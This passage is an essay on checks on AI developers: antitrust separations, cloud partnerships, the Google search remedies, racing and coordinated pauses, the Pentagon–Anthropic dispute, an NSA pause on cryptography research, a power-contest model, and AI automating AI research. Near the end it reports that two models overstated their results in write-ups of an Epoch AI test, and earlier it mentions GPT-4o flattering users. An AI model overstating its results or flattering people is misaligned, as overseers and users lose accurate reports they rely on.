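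### Railways, banks and AT&T

By 1900 six American companies, most of them railways, owned 90 per cent of the country's anthracite, a hard coal. Independent mines needed the railways to reach their customers, but the railways wouldn't give them enough wagons. In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they produced or owned.

The railways looked for ways around the ban. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a genuinely separate company in which it held shares. In 1915 the court ruled that a railway had not really separated from a coal company it had spun off, because the railway's vice-president ran the coal company, the two firms shared directors and an office building, and the railway dictated the terms of their contract. A ban on ownership achieves little if contracts and shared managers leave the same people in charge.

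Congress separated banking from commerce in 1956. Lina Khan illustrates the danger of combining them with the example of a bank that owns a copper business and could refuse loans to competing copper firms. But the 1956 law covered only companies that owned at least two banks. By 1970 the six largest American banks had avoided the law by setting up holding companies with one bank each, and Congress had to close the gap.

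The best-known break-up is that of the telephone company AT&T. In the 1970s it ran local networks and a long-distance service, and made telephone equipment. The government sued in 1974, partly because AT&T had refused to connect competitors to its local networks. Under a settlement in 1982, AT&T gave up its local companies, which had to offer every long-distance carrier connections of equal type, quality and price. Separation may need less monitoring than a conduct rule, but in this case a federal judge, Harold Greene, still had to supervise the settlement for twelve years.

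### Where the AI industry could be cut

The AI industry has four main layers, each of which depends on the one below it.

| Layer | What it supplies | Some of the companies in it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Chatbots, coding tools, search engines and other products | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta |
| Models | Trained systems such as Claude and Gemini | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX |
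| Cloud | Data centres that rent out computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, SpaceX |
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon |

Google operates in all four layers. Amazon and Microsoft also train models, and each owns a large stake in a leading developer. Lawmakers could separate any two layers or break up a single developer.

| Cut | Who would have to sell what | Abuse it would stop | Power it would leave untouched |
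|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips and cloud | Google and Amazon would sell their chip-design businesses | A cloud company keeping its best chips from rivals | Nvidia's strong position in chips |
| Between cloud and models | Google would sell its cloud business or Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft would sell their models and their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX would sell xAI or stop renting out data centres | A landlord starving a rival developer of computing power or using its secrets | Developers' decisions about what to train, use and release |
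| Between models and applications | Google would part Gemini from Search and Android. OpenAI would sell ChatGPT, and Anthropic its Claude apps | A developer cutting off an app that competes with its own | Control of the most capable models, including unreleased ones |
| Through one developer | OpenAI, for example, would divide its staff and computers between two new companies | High prices or poor service from a dominant developer | The same capabilities, now in two companies |

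Separating cloud computing from model development most resembles separating railways from coal. It would help Anthropic, which rents computing power from Google and SpaceX and competes with both, because Anthropic would keep all its businesses and have less to fear from its suppliers. The separation would therefore free a frontier developer more than it would bind one. It would also cut Gemini off from Google's cloud income and perhaps make it more dependent on outside investors, who mostly reward growth.

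Separating models from applications would do more for a developer's customers. Anthropic was selling its own coding tool when it cut off Windsurf in 2025. A developer that sold only models would have less reason to treat Windsurf as a competitor. But a chatbot is little more than a model with a window to type in, so lawmakers would struggle to say where the model ends and the application begins. American telecoms regulators had similar trouble in the 1970s when they tried to separate data processing from communications, and they had to redraw the line within ten years.

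Breaking up a single AI developer differs from breaking up an oil company because AI models can be copied. When a court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, each refinery could go to only one successor. Two successors to OpenAI could each take a full copy of its best model, so only the researchers and computers would need to be divided. Both companies would start with the same dangerous capabilities, and thieves would have two places to steal the model from.

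The conflict of interest that matters most for safety is that developers test their own models and lose money if the models fail. None of these separations addresses it. After Enron collapsed, Congress responded to a similar conflict in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. A comparable rule could bar anyone who evaluates a frontier model from owning shares in its developer or selling the developer other services. That would be a much smaller change than breaking up Google, and it would do more to make safety tests trustworthy.

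### Partnerships between cloud companies and developers

Cloud companies have gained influence over AI developers without buying them outright. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on confidential documents about three partnerships, which the agency's staff obtained using compulsory powers. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

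Much of this money went back to the investors, because the developers had promised to spend it on their cloud services. In return for investing, some investors received rights to be consulted and some received exclusive rights. The investors could also learn about a developer's finances, customers and methods while building competing models. The FTC staff worried that a cloud company might limit other developers' access to chips, and that its partner would find it hard to leave.

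The staff did not say whether any of this was illegal, and their documents went only up to September 2024. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, said it was uncertain how much the FTC's findings would matter under the Trump administration. Anthropic has since reduced its dependence on any one partner by also renting from Microsoft and SpaceX, which was possible because several suppliers wanted its business.

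European authorities found these partnerships hard to challenge under merger law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority dropped its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic in 2024 because neither deal met the legal test for a merger. In March 2025 it closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI after finding that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. Yet in 2023 that influence had helped Sam Altman defeat OpenAI's board. The railways' spun-off coal companies had shown a similar weakness in a law that dealt mainly with ownership.

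Britain and the European Union have made more use of conduct rules and duties to give access. In October 2025 Britain's competition authority gave itself power to set rules for Google's search business, including its AI summaries but not the Gemini assistant. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms. A month later it opened a case about Meta's plan to keep other companies' general chatbots off WhatsApp while its own remained. In January 2026 it started work on how Google must open Android to rival AI services. These measures could give users more choice of chatbot, but none of them concerns how safely a company builds one.

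### What a court ordered Google to do

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully kept a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It had also asked for Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025 after Anthropic objected.

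Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy* reports that he thought generative AI might transform search, since tens of millions of people already asked chatbots for information they once looked up on Google. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) notes that generative AI was almost absent from the case when it began in 2020.

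The final judgment of December 2025 lasts six years and requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results. It also bars Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Nobody had shown that Gemini was a monopoly, so the judge was trying to stop Google from extending its power in search to AI.

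Google may still pay to be the default, as long as the contract isn't exclusive. The American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group that wants tougher measures, estimates in *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* that Google pays Apple $20 billion a year for default placement in search. The group says Google also pays Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant on Samsung phones. Lina Khan found that the lawmakers behind several older separations had the same worry, that companies would use protected profits to take over the next market.

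Google appealed the ruling, and the Justice Department and a group of states also appealed because they thought the remedies were too weak. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the case began. A frontier developer's lead usually lasts a few months, so a court this slow will often rule on market conditions that no longer exist.

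American judges have also been reluctant to order break-ups. In a separate case about Google's advertising technology, a judge in Virginia told the company to open up its system but refused to order a break-up. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that all three attempts so far to break up large technology companies have failed, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

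### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The case for intervention would be stronger if the market were certain to end up with a single developer. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two, however the two divide the output. Water supply is a standard example, because a second set of pipes under the same street would be wasteful.

AI looks similar, since a model costs a great deal to train and very little to use. Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman also describe a feedback loop, in which a popular model collects more data from its users, improves, and attracts more users.

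Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs are small compared with the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model like GPT-5, $5 billion to run it for OpenAI's users, and $13 billion of revenue in 2025. A single company would spend $6 billion to serve all those users. Two companies that each trained a model and served half the users would spend $7 billion in total. On these figures, AI does fit the formula for a natural monopoly, but training a second model wastes only $1 billion, and the revenue could pay for several competing models.

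Copying last year's best model is also much cheaper than building this year's. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later.

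They doubt the feedback loop too. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which depends more on good practice problems than on having many users. Training on users' approval can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began to flatter people.

The market so far fits Goldstein and Salib's view, because several developers have stayed close at the frontier. Barnett (2026) also sees little basis yet for antitrust action in generative AI, partly because the large platforms compete with one another in every layer. But Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips, cloud services and companies that own several layers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks those are the main sources of power, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon control the computers, data and products that developers need. It may also become harder to imitate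 leading models cheaply if developers keep their best models to themselves, since imitators often learn from a released model's answers.

Competition might not make the companies much less powerful. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but fierce competition leaves them only 1 per cent of it as profit. No company could raise its prices far, yet together the four would do about 6 per cent of the world's economic work. Goldstein and Salib call such companies immensely powerful. Low prices would not help people harmed in other ways, such as by a model's attack on their hospital.

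### Would more rivals mean a faster race?

If AI developers are already moving too fast to be safe, breaking them up could make the problem worse by speeding up innovation, which competition authorities usually welcome. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can each gain speed by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

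More companies also make a voluntary pause harder to keep. Suppose each company has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise to wait six months, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them wait is about 66 per cent with four companies and 43 per cent with eight. The real odds are probably worse, because one company's defection gives the others a reason to follow.

Google's history supports this worry. In 2017 it had the money, the computers and the transformer, the newly invented design behind modern language models. Goldstein and Salib treat the later success of OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that newcomers could still compete. But Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA and kept it from general release. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google released its own chatbot, Bard, to the public within four months.

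Anthropic says competition is why it isn't slowing down much on its own. As Mowshowitz reads its stock-market filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but the rest of its plan to pace AI development has to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to help build better AI. The 14-day wait it later promised is a small exception.

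A monopoly would have more time for safety tests, but nobody could make it use that time well. Customers, employees and governments would have no other developer to turn to. The objection that competition leaves less time for safety tests is much stronger against dividing a developer in two than against separating cloud companies from model developers, because that separation would leave the number of developers about the same.

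### May competitors agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new products can look like a cartel, since customers get less than competition would have given them. Companies face fines of up to $100 million, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and anyone who suffers a loss can sue for three times the damage.

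Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry couldn't excuse itself by arguing that competition was harmful. AI developers could argue that their case is different if they agreed on a specific safety test instead of a general delay, but they can't be sure that a court would accept this.

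In September 2026, a lawsuit accused the leading AI developers of an illegal agreement after the heads of those companies publicly backed slower progress. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Lawyers can quote public agreement about a danger to support such a lawsuit, though it doesn't prove a secret deal.

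Companies and legislators have proposed two kinds of antitrust exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026, which would let AI companies share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to pass an exemption as part of a larger defence bill. Sharing warnings is fairly easy to defend, because a company that learns of a new attack can fix its model without delaying anything.

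AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt by the largest companies to keep challengers out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and want safety talks to take another form. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers the narrower legal question of whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation or the agencies need to give clearer guidance.

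The critics have good reason to be suspicious. If the four largest developers could decide together when to stop, they could stop just after pulling ahead of a fifth. They could also use their meetings to discuss prices or divide up customers. But the companies' fear of lawsuits is also reasonable, and nobody should have to risk prison to make a genuine safety agreement.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a possible compromise. It lets companies coordinate in an emergency under a government-approved agreement, with officials present at their meetings, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to help companies coordinate medical supplies. A similar agreement for AI could cover only specified dangers, expire after a few months, and require the companies to publish its terms. An outside evaluator would need to confirm that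 the companies had slowed development, including of models they used only internally.

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering every frontier developer to pause under specified conditions. Companies don't form a cartel by obeying the same law, and the Sherman Act doesn't stop them from lobbying for that law together. The companies would lose control over when the pause began and ended, so one that wanted to restart early would have to persuade the government instead of three competitors.

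## What if the state that binds the company is itself unchecked?

A government that can order all developers to pause can also order them to work for it. The strongest outside checks on AI companies are courts, regulators and competition authorities, which are all parts of the state. Even a trust or a shareholder needs a court to enforce its rights. If these checks work well, officials gain influence over systems that can break into computers, sort through private data and perhaps guide weapons, so the state then needs a check of its own, as Enkidu did.

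A government that answers to voters, independent courts and a free press can hold such power fairly safely. But those institutions see the least of military and intelligence work, where governments have some of their strongest reasons to want frontier models.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, in July 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions. The military could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

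In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, told his staff to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept the term. Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to compel its help under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused on 26 February, and pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

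People usually associate the label "supply-chain risk" with suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for spying or sabotage. Hegseth formally applied it to Anthropic on 3 March. Three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

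OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic refused. It let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract still ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards. OpenAI's limits relied heavily on existing law, whereas Anthropic's would have applied even to uses that the law allowed.

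Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "illegal and baseless" and called it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

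On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court probably would, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. By early December the court had not announced a decision. Even a victory for Anthropic would come months after the deadline for removing Claude.

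### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The government argues that when a supplier forbids a lawful use, it makes military policy for the whole country, which should be left to the president and Congress because voters elect them and nobody elected Amodei. It adds that commanders need to know a system won't refuse an order during an operation. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) sides with the government and stresses that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

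Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline to sell. The Pentagon had other suppliers and signed with one of them a day later. Amodei also argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. In his view, surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI that can assemble a detailed profile of anyone from data the government can legally buy.

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility. It also said he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also finds the ruling troubling, and argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)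 that more kinds of conduct can now count as a supply-chain risk.

The two sides' basic claims are compatible. Anthropic can refuse to sell a model without limits, and the Pentagon can decline to buy on those terms. The designation goes further because it also restricts what other companies may use, and every contractor can now see what it might lose by refusing.

Anthropic's contract was never good long-term protection for the public. The company could have dropped the limits later, as Google dropped its weapons pledge, and the Pentagon could buy from a competitor that never asked for them. "All lawful uses" is also weak protection, because government lawyers are usually the first to interpret the law and often do so in secret. Congress could write both limits into a statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. A statute would also answer the government's main objection,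 because elected officials would have set the limits.

### The cryptography findings

While that case continued, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the government some very sensitive information. The companies announced in a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, but they don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers.

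The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Withholding the methods isn't suspicious in itself. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two earlier attacks that the company did publish, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

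The government first told the public about the new findings on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster. It said leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some current systems (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The warnings that week were so confusing that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

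By then the NSA had privately asked for a pause in cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. Two sources told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

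The NSA is also considering rules that would give it the first look at any significant finding and require security clearances for sensitive work. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

### Who checked whom?

The companies had the advantage at first, because the NSA learned of the weaknesses from them. Then the NSA apparently stopped research inside three frontier developers, long before there was any product to release, and it seems to have done so with a request. No court, shareholder or civilian regulator is known to have done as much.

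The companies had some reservations about it. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions of this kind. But the joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Geo News also reports that researchers were frustrated. One source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

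Hardly anyone outside the government could check the NSA in turn, and its motives are mixed, because a software flaw that endangers hospitals can also help it spy. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years, and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen its hacking tool. In 2017, attackers used that tool in WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

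The NSA did better this time, warning the public sooner than the companies expected. VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". Others doubt that a pause can work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans can't.

The pause seems to be part of a wider pattern of intervention. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". The government has also intervened publicly. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, and ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) describes security experts' objections.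 *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that later that month the commerce secretary decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and allowed companies and agencies to use Mythos.

The US government can therefore hold back a model even though Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Such a law could limit this power as well as confirm it. For example, it could require the NSA to tell the congressional intelligence committees about every pause it requests, and it could end each pause after 90 days unless a judge renewed it. The details could stay secret, but someone outside the agency would know about the pause and could end it.

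### Independent, fused or publicly owned

A company and a state can be more or less closely connected. An independent company sells to the government but can refuse. A fused company stays in private hands but does so much secret work for the government that neither can easily act without the other. Under public ownership, the government owns the developer or a large part of it.

| Arrangement | Who decides how the models are used | Checks that survive | Checks that weaken |
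|---|---|---|---|
| Independent company | Executives, within the law | Staff, trusts, investors, customers, courts and regulators, with all their existing faults | Regulators, if the company captures them |
| Fused company | Executives and officials together, often in secret | Congress, some courts, and rival suppliers if the government keeps them | Staff, customers, state regulators and most lawsuits |
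| Public ownership | Officials | Elections, legislators' control of the budget, public auditors and courts | Investors, competition and independent regulators |

Fusion does the most damage to checks that depend on information. An engineer who describes a classified project to a journalist could go to prison. California's attorney general may have no right to see the project at all. If a victim sues, the federal government can ask the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case.

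Public ownership has a better claim to legitimacy, because citizens can vote out the people in charge. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take a 50 per cent stake in AI companies. At Anthropic, half the ordinary shares would not give the government control, because the founders' single share could still outvote them. But the government would have a superstakeholder's motive, since the Treasury would bear half of any loss when a regulator held back a profitable model.

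The United States has tried public ownership of a dangerous technology. In 1946 Congress put nuclear materials and the plants that made them under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and set up a joint committee with a right to full information about its work. The commission later had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and critics thought it neglected safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to different agencies. A publicly owned AI developer would likewise need an inspector from outside the agency that ran it.

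### One allied project

A shared project would spread control among several governments. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow in stages and eventually absorb the remaining projects, so that frontier training took place at a few heavily secured sites. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules on frontier AI.

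A joint project would concentrate AI development a great deal. Belfield answers that rising costs will concentrate it anyway, because only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training. On this view, a joint project should be compared with a giant corporate project or a single country's, and it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than either.

The comparison is fair if costs limit the field to one or two developers, but so far several companies have stayed close to the frontier. Merging them would leave researchers with no rival to join and governments with no second supplier. There would also be no competitor whose safety record could be compared with the merged project's.

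Allies could restrain the United States only if the project needed something they controlled. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. An ally with nothing comparable could complain but would probably have to accept the outcome. A written veto over military uses would help if some of the project's computers were outside the country most likely to ignore it. Countries outside the alliance would have no veto, and the chip rules would make it hard for them to build an alternative. They would be in much the same position as the people of Bengal, who got no vote when the Crown replaced the East India Company.

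### When company and state restrain each other

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because the contract was worth at most about 0.4 per cent of the company's likely revenue for 2026. A company that earned most of its money from the military would probably have given in. The Pentagon had other suppliers. Since each side could manage without the other, they argued in public, where judges and voters could see what each wanted.

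A company and a state are more likely to collude when each can offer the other something and the harm falls on someone else. After the attacks of September 2001, AT&T and other American telephone companies helped the NSA collect their customers' communications without warrants. Another company, Qwest, reportedly refused to hand over call records without legal approval. A retired AT&T technician, Mark Klein, revealed part of the programme in 2006, and customers sued. Two years later Congress gave the companies immunity from the lawsuits, and the courts dismissed them.

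AI companies and the government could easily make a similar bargain. The companies want contracts, protection from lawsuits and permission to coordinate with each other, and the government wants early access to their models. Since the White House Accord, signed four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court, the two sides have had more chances to trade these things in private. Some cooperation is necessary, because nobody should publish a working attack on the internet's encryption. But Congress could refuse to grant companies immunity for helping with unlawful surveillance, which would give them a financial reason to say no.

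## Do the checks weaken as AI does more of the work?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because neither side badly needed the other. Most checks on a developer work because the developer needs other people. It needs researchers to build its models, customers to pay for them, and investors to cover any shortfall. If AI takes over much of the work, the developer will need some of these people less, and they would lose leverage even if no law or charter changed.

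### A contest with three outcomes

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson model the corridor mathematically as a contest between civil society and the elite that controls the state. Each side has a stock of power between 0 and 1, which shrinks unless that side keeps investing in it. The two then fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The stronger side usually wins, but luck also matters.

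A little extra power improves a player's chances most when the two sides are evenly matched, so both sides have more reason to invest in power when the contest is close than when it is lopsided. In the model, power is also harder to build from a low base, because a society with no unions or associations has to start them from nothing.

Three stable outcomes follow, depending on the starting balance between state and society. If the two start close together, both rise to full power, which is the shackled Leviathan. If either starts well ahead, the other's power falls to zero. A despotic state, where society has no power, ends up weaker than a shackled one because it doesn't have to compete with society.

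Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with Prussia and Switzerland, which shared many institutions around 1600. In 1653 Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, negotiated a grant of 530,000 thalers over six years from a representative assembly. He collected the money himself, used it to start building a bureaucracy, and later taxed without the assembly's consent. Swiss communities kept their assemblies and fought their local lords without losing. By 1860 Prussia raised about 5 per cent of national income in taxes and Switzerland perhaps 10 per cent, though the Swiss figure is a rough estimate because records of local taxes are missing.

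### A company in the state's place

Suppose a company takes the place of the state, and "society" means everyone who might check it. Society starts with a power of 0.4 and the company with 0.5. These starting values and the cuts in cost below are illustrative, not estimates of anyone's real power. The other settings come from Acemoglu and Robinson's simulation, except that the prize for winning is 1 instead of 0.6, because at 0.6 both sides would lose power even if they were evenly matched.

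Each side's power changes in each period by:

*h* ÷ (6.5 × cost) − 0.1

Here *h* is the benefit of a little more power, and equals ½(1 + cos(π × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two sides. "Cost" starts at 1, and 0.1 is the amount that wears away. A side whose power is below 0.35 also uses extra resources to rebuild it.

At the start, the gap is 0.1 and *h* is about 0.98, so each side gains 0.05 per period. If AI cuts the company's cost to a quarter, the company gains 0.50 per period while society still gains 0.05, so the gap widens and *h* falls. Once the gap passes 0.4, society no longer invests enough to replace what it loses.

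| Cost of gaining power | Society's power | Company's power |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged for both | Rises to 1 | Rises to 1 |
| Company's falls to a quarter | Peaks near 0.42, then falls to 0 | Reaches 1, then settles near 0.74 |
| Company's falls to a quarter, and society's halves at the same time | Rises to 1 | Rises to 1 |
| The same, but society's halves one period later | Rises to 1 | Rises to 1 |
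| The same, but society's halves three periods later | Falls to 0 | Reaches 1, then settles near 0.74 |

Society can survive with a smaller benefit from AI than the company gets, but not if the benefit comes too late. A period has no fixed length in years, but the company takes about ten periods to reach full power when costs don't change.

Society's recovery also depends on the limit of 1, because a company that reaches it has to wait while society catches up. Without a limit, a company that could build power at half society's cost would keep pulling away. Real companies face limits such as the supply of chips and electricity, but nobody knows how firm those would be if AI could design better chips and more efficient models.

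Acemoglu and Robinson also have a more hopeful result. If both sides care enough about the distant future, only the balanced outcome is stable, because a side that has fallen behind keeps investing for later contests. A legislature that funds its AI regulator one year at a time isn't making that kind of long-term investment.

### How much of the research AI already does

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. People still set the priorities and judged the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents had spread through most stages of research since January but rarely did high-level planning.

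METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had a much closer look at Anthropic. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

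METR also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

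The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

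One likely reason is that real research involves a lot of work that software can't mark right or wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

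Epoch AI tested this kind of work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

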